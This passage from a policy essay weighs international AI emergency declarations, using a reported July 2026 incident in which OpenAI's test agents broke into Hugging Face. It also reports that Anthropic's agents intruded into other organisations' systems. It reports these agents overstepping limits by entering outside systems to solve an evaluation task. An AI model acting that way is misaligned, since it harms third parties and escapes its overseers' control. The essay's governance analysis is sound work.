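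**The host states are powerful rivals.** A country with an Ebola epidemic usually needs foreign money and experts. The United States and China, which host the leading AI developers, do not depend on an international body in the same way. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections of confidential models and training, while the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry through an international agreement. Each might also suspect the other of using a declaration to slow it down.

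### What could a declaration have done about Hugging Face?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. An international body that relied on public information would have learned of the attack three days after it ended, and which developer was responsible four days after that.

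No declaration could have stopped the attack. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, and its agents had accessed other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An earlier report from the company would have gained much more time than a faster international committee. Coordinated advice after 20 July could still have helped find other victims, preserve evidence, and check whether other developers had the same problem.

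The incident would probably have met the adapted version of WHO's test for notification, because it was unusual and people in many countries use the platform. It would probably not have met Truby's definition of an emergency, because it did not exceed any country's capacity to cope. OpenAI said that the agents were trying to solve an evaluation problem and were not acting with malicious intent (Fortune (2026)), but their purpose makes no difference to either test.

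Suppose an international body had issued a lower-level alert on 21 July, valid until 4 August. **The following draft is illustrative. No organisation issued or proposed it.**

The state where the developer is based should:

1. Confirm that the developer has stopped the agents involved and any similar tests, and that they will not restart until outside experts have checked the new safeguards.
2. Make sure that the developer preserves all relevant logs, messages and model versions from at least the previous three months.
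3. Have the developer warn every organisation whose systems the agents may have entered, and inform the governments concerned within 24 hours.
4. Give independent investigators access to the records and staff they need, and let them choose the period they examine.
5. Ask other developers on its territory to look for similar behaviour and report back within seven days.

States with affected systems should:

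1. Help the affected organisations secure their systems and find out whether anyone still has unauthorised access.
2. Preserve evidence before restoring systems, unless the delay would endanger people.
3. Report the known damage to the international body, even if the cause is uncertain.

All other states should:

1. Name a contact point that is available at all hours, and ask operators of essential services whether they depend on an affected system.
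2. Not block the developer's public services or Hugging Face in general, because there is no evidence so far that doing so would reduce the risk. The body will reconsider this advice if such evidence appears.
3. Report any stricter measure within 48 hours, with the reasons and an end date.

The United States would have belonged to the first two groups, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies. It would also have had to accept the advice and find a legal way to carry it out.

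The advice on records could have helped investigators trace the problem to its origin. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the incident's two outside reviewers, to examine only events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). Yet OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Under the draft, the preserved records would have gone back to 21 April. The request to other developers would have been useful too, because Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems.

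### What would an excess measure be?

An excess measure would be any state restriction stricter than the body advised. Plausible examples are blocking all foreign AI models, cutting access to cloud computing, and halting chip exports.

Blocking foreign models resembles an entry ban based on nationality, because it treats every foreign model as equally dangerous. Cutting cloud access could stop a particular system if the cloud company was running it, but a general cut-off would also affect hospitals and businesses unconnected to the incident. Suspending one customer's account would be much easier to justify.

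A halt to chip exports would do little in the first days of an emergency because existing chips would keep running. The World Internet Conference's experts argue that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, which have an interest in that conclusion, but the point about timing does not depend on their argument. Chip controls may serve other purposes, such as slowing a rival's military development, but a government that presented them as emergency measures would still have to explain how they reduced the danger from the incident.

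Suppose that on 21 July a country with no known victims had blocked all foreign AI models for 30 days. A test like the one in Article 43 of the Regulations would require evidence on several points.

| Question | What the government could show | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Would the block protect at least as well as the advice? | Residents would use fewer foreign models | How much of the risk comes from use inside the country |
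| Is there a scientific basis? | One developer's agents had broken into outside systems under test | Whether other developers' models and publicly available services behave in the same way |
| Is there a milder alternative? | Officials may find it hard to tell risky uses from safe ones | How well limits on agents, or closer monitoring of networks, would work |
| Is the measure consistent? | Foreign developers are harder to inspect | Whether domestic models are safer |

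The block would probably fail the first question. The attack came from OpenAI's own tests, so stopping residents of another country from using its products would not have kept such agents away from that country's computers.

An example with invented numbers shows why the source of the risk matters. Suppose a country expects 100 serious intrusions by AI agents in a year, ten of them from residents' use of foreign models. A perfect block on those models could prevent only those ten. If the block also deprived security teams of tools that would have stopped 15 other intrusions, the country would have five more intrusions than without it. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for either effect.

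A narrower measure would have a better chance. The country could keep the developer's agents out of hospital and power networks for two weeks while experts checked whether the public versions shared the fault. The country would still need some evidence that they might share it, but the restriction would do much less harm if the suspicion was wrong.

Before an emergency, a government could also set conditions for access to its market. French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested making market access conditional on the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Companies would know these conditions in advance, whereas a sudden block could leave customers without a service they relied on.

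### The case for non-binding advice

The body could issue non-binding advice without a new treaty and change it as soon as new facts arrived. The advice would give governments a common account of an incident and a list of useful checks. Small countries would benefit most, because few of them have the staff to investigate an advanced AI system themselves.

Powerful governments would probably ignore any advice that hurt their own companies. But much of the advice would be technical, like WHO's warning about the Ebola test, and a state that learned of a weakness in its hospitals' software would presumably want to fix it.

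More seriously, a declaration could prompt governments to block foreign competitors, much as WHO's declarations seem to have prompted border closures. A lower alert level and clear reasons against broad blocks might reduce this danger, but probably would not remove it.

### The case for three binding duties

A treaty could make only three duties binding and leave everything else as advice. States would have to notify others of serious incidents, make companies preserve their logs, and give investigators access. Like the reporting duties in Article 43, these would not depend on the international body being right about the danger.

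Other dangerous industries already have similar rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that American nuclear power plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity. The paper proposes that AI companies also notify the government quickly, and that an agency then coordinate containment if necessary. An international deadline should likewise start when the company discovers the incident.

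Companies might worry that an incident report would be used against them. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends this principle to encourage companies to share information quickly.

Access for investigators would be the hardest duty to agree on. A government could fear that foreign inspectors would steal a model or learn about its military uses. Rules like those for international air accidents could partly address this fear. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed and built may send representatives. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Under similar rules, AI investigators could examine logs on an AI company's premises without taking a copy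 of the model.

The main weakness is that the United States or China might not join. Other countries could make the same duties a condition for selling AI services in their markets, but this would do little about private tests abroad. A treaty that included only one of the two would be useful but would leave a large gap.

### The case against a declaration body

Opponents can argue that technical experts respond to digital emergencies better without a political body above them. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that an independent researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying an internet address. A committee that met the next morning would have been too late to help.

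That is a good reason to leave containment to technical teams, but international advice can still be useful. Some British hospital organisations shut down their systems because they had not received central guidance early enough. An international body could have collected reliable instructions and sent them to countries with less expertise, without taking charge of the technical response.

Opponents also have reason to fear that politics would hinder cooperation. During COVID-19, disputes over the origin of the virus and distrust of experts made cooperation harder. An AI body could face the same problem immediately if it had to announce that an American or Chinese model was responsible. It could publish its technical findings separately from its advice to governments, and wait to name a developer until the evidence was strong. But if it waited too long, the developer's home state would not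 know that it had to act.

A false alarm could also do lasting damage. Companies might lose customers, and governments might ignore the next warning. Time limits and a low-level alert would limit the harm from a mistake, but they would not help if the body's members mainly wanted to harm a rival's industry.

These objections apply more strongly to a body that can order systems to shut down than to one that collects reports and advises governments. Existing organisations could take on the reporting and advisory work, as Truby proposes, starting with a list of emergency contacts and a common form for reporting incidents. Governments could test both in joint exercises before deciding whether anyone should have the power to declare an AI emergency.
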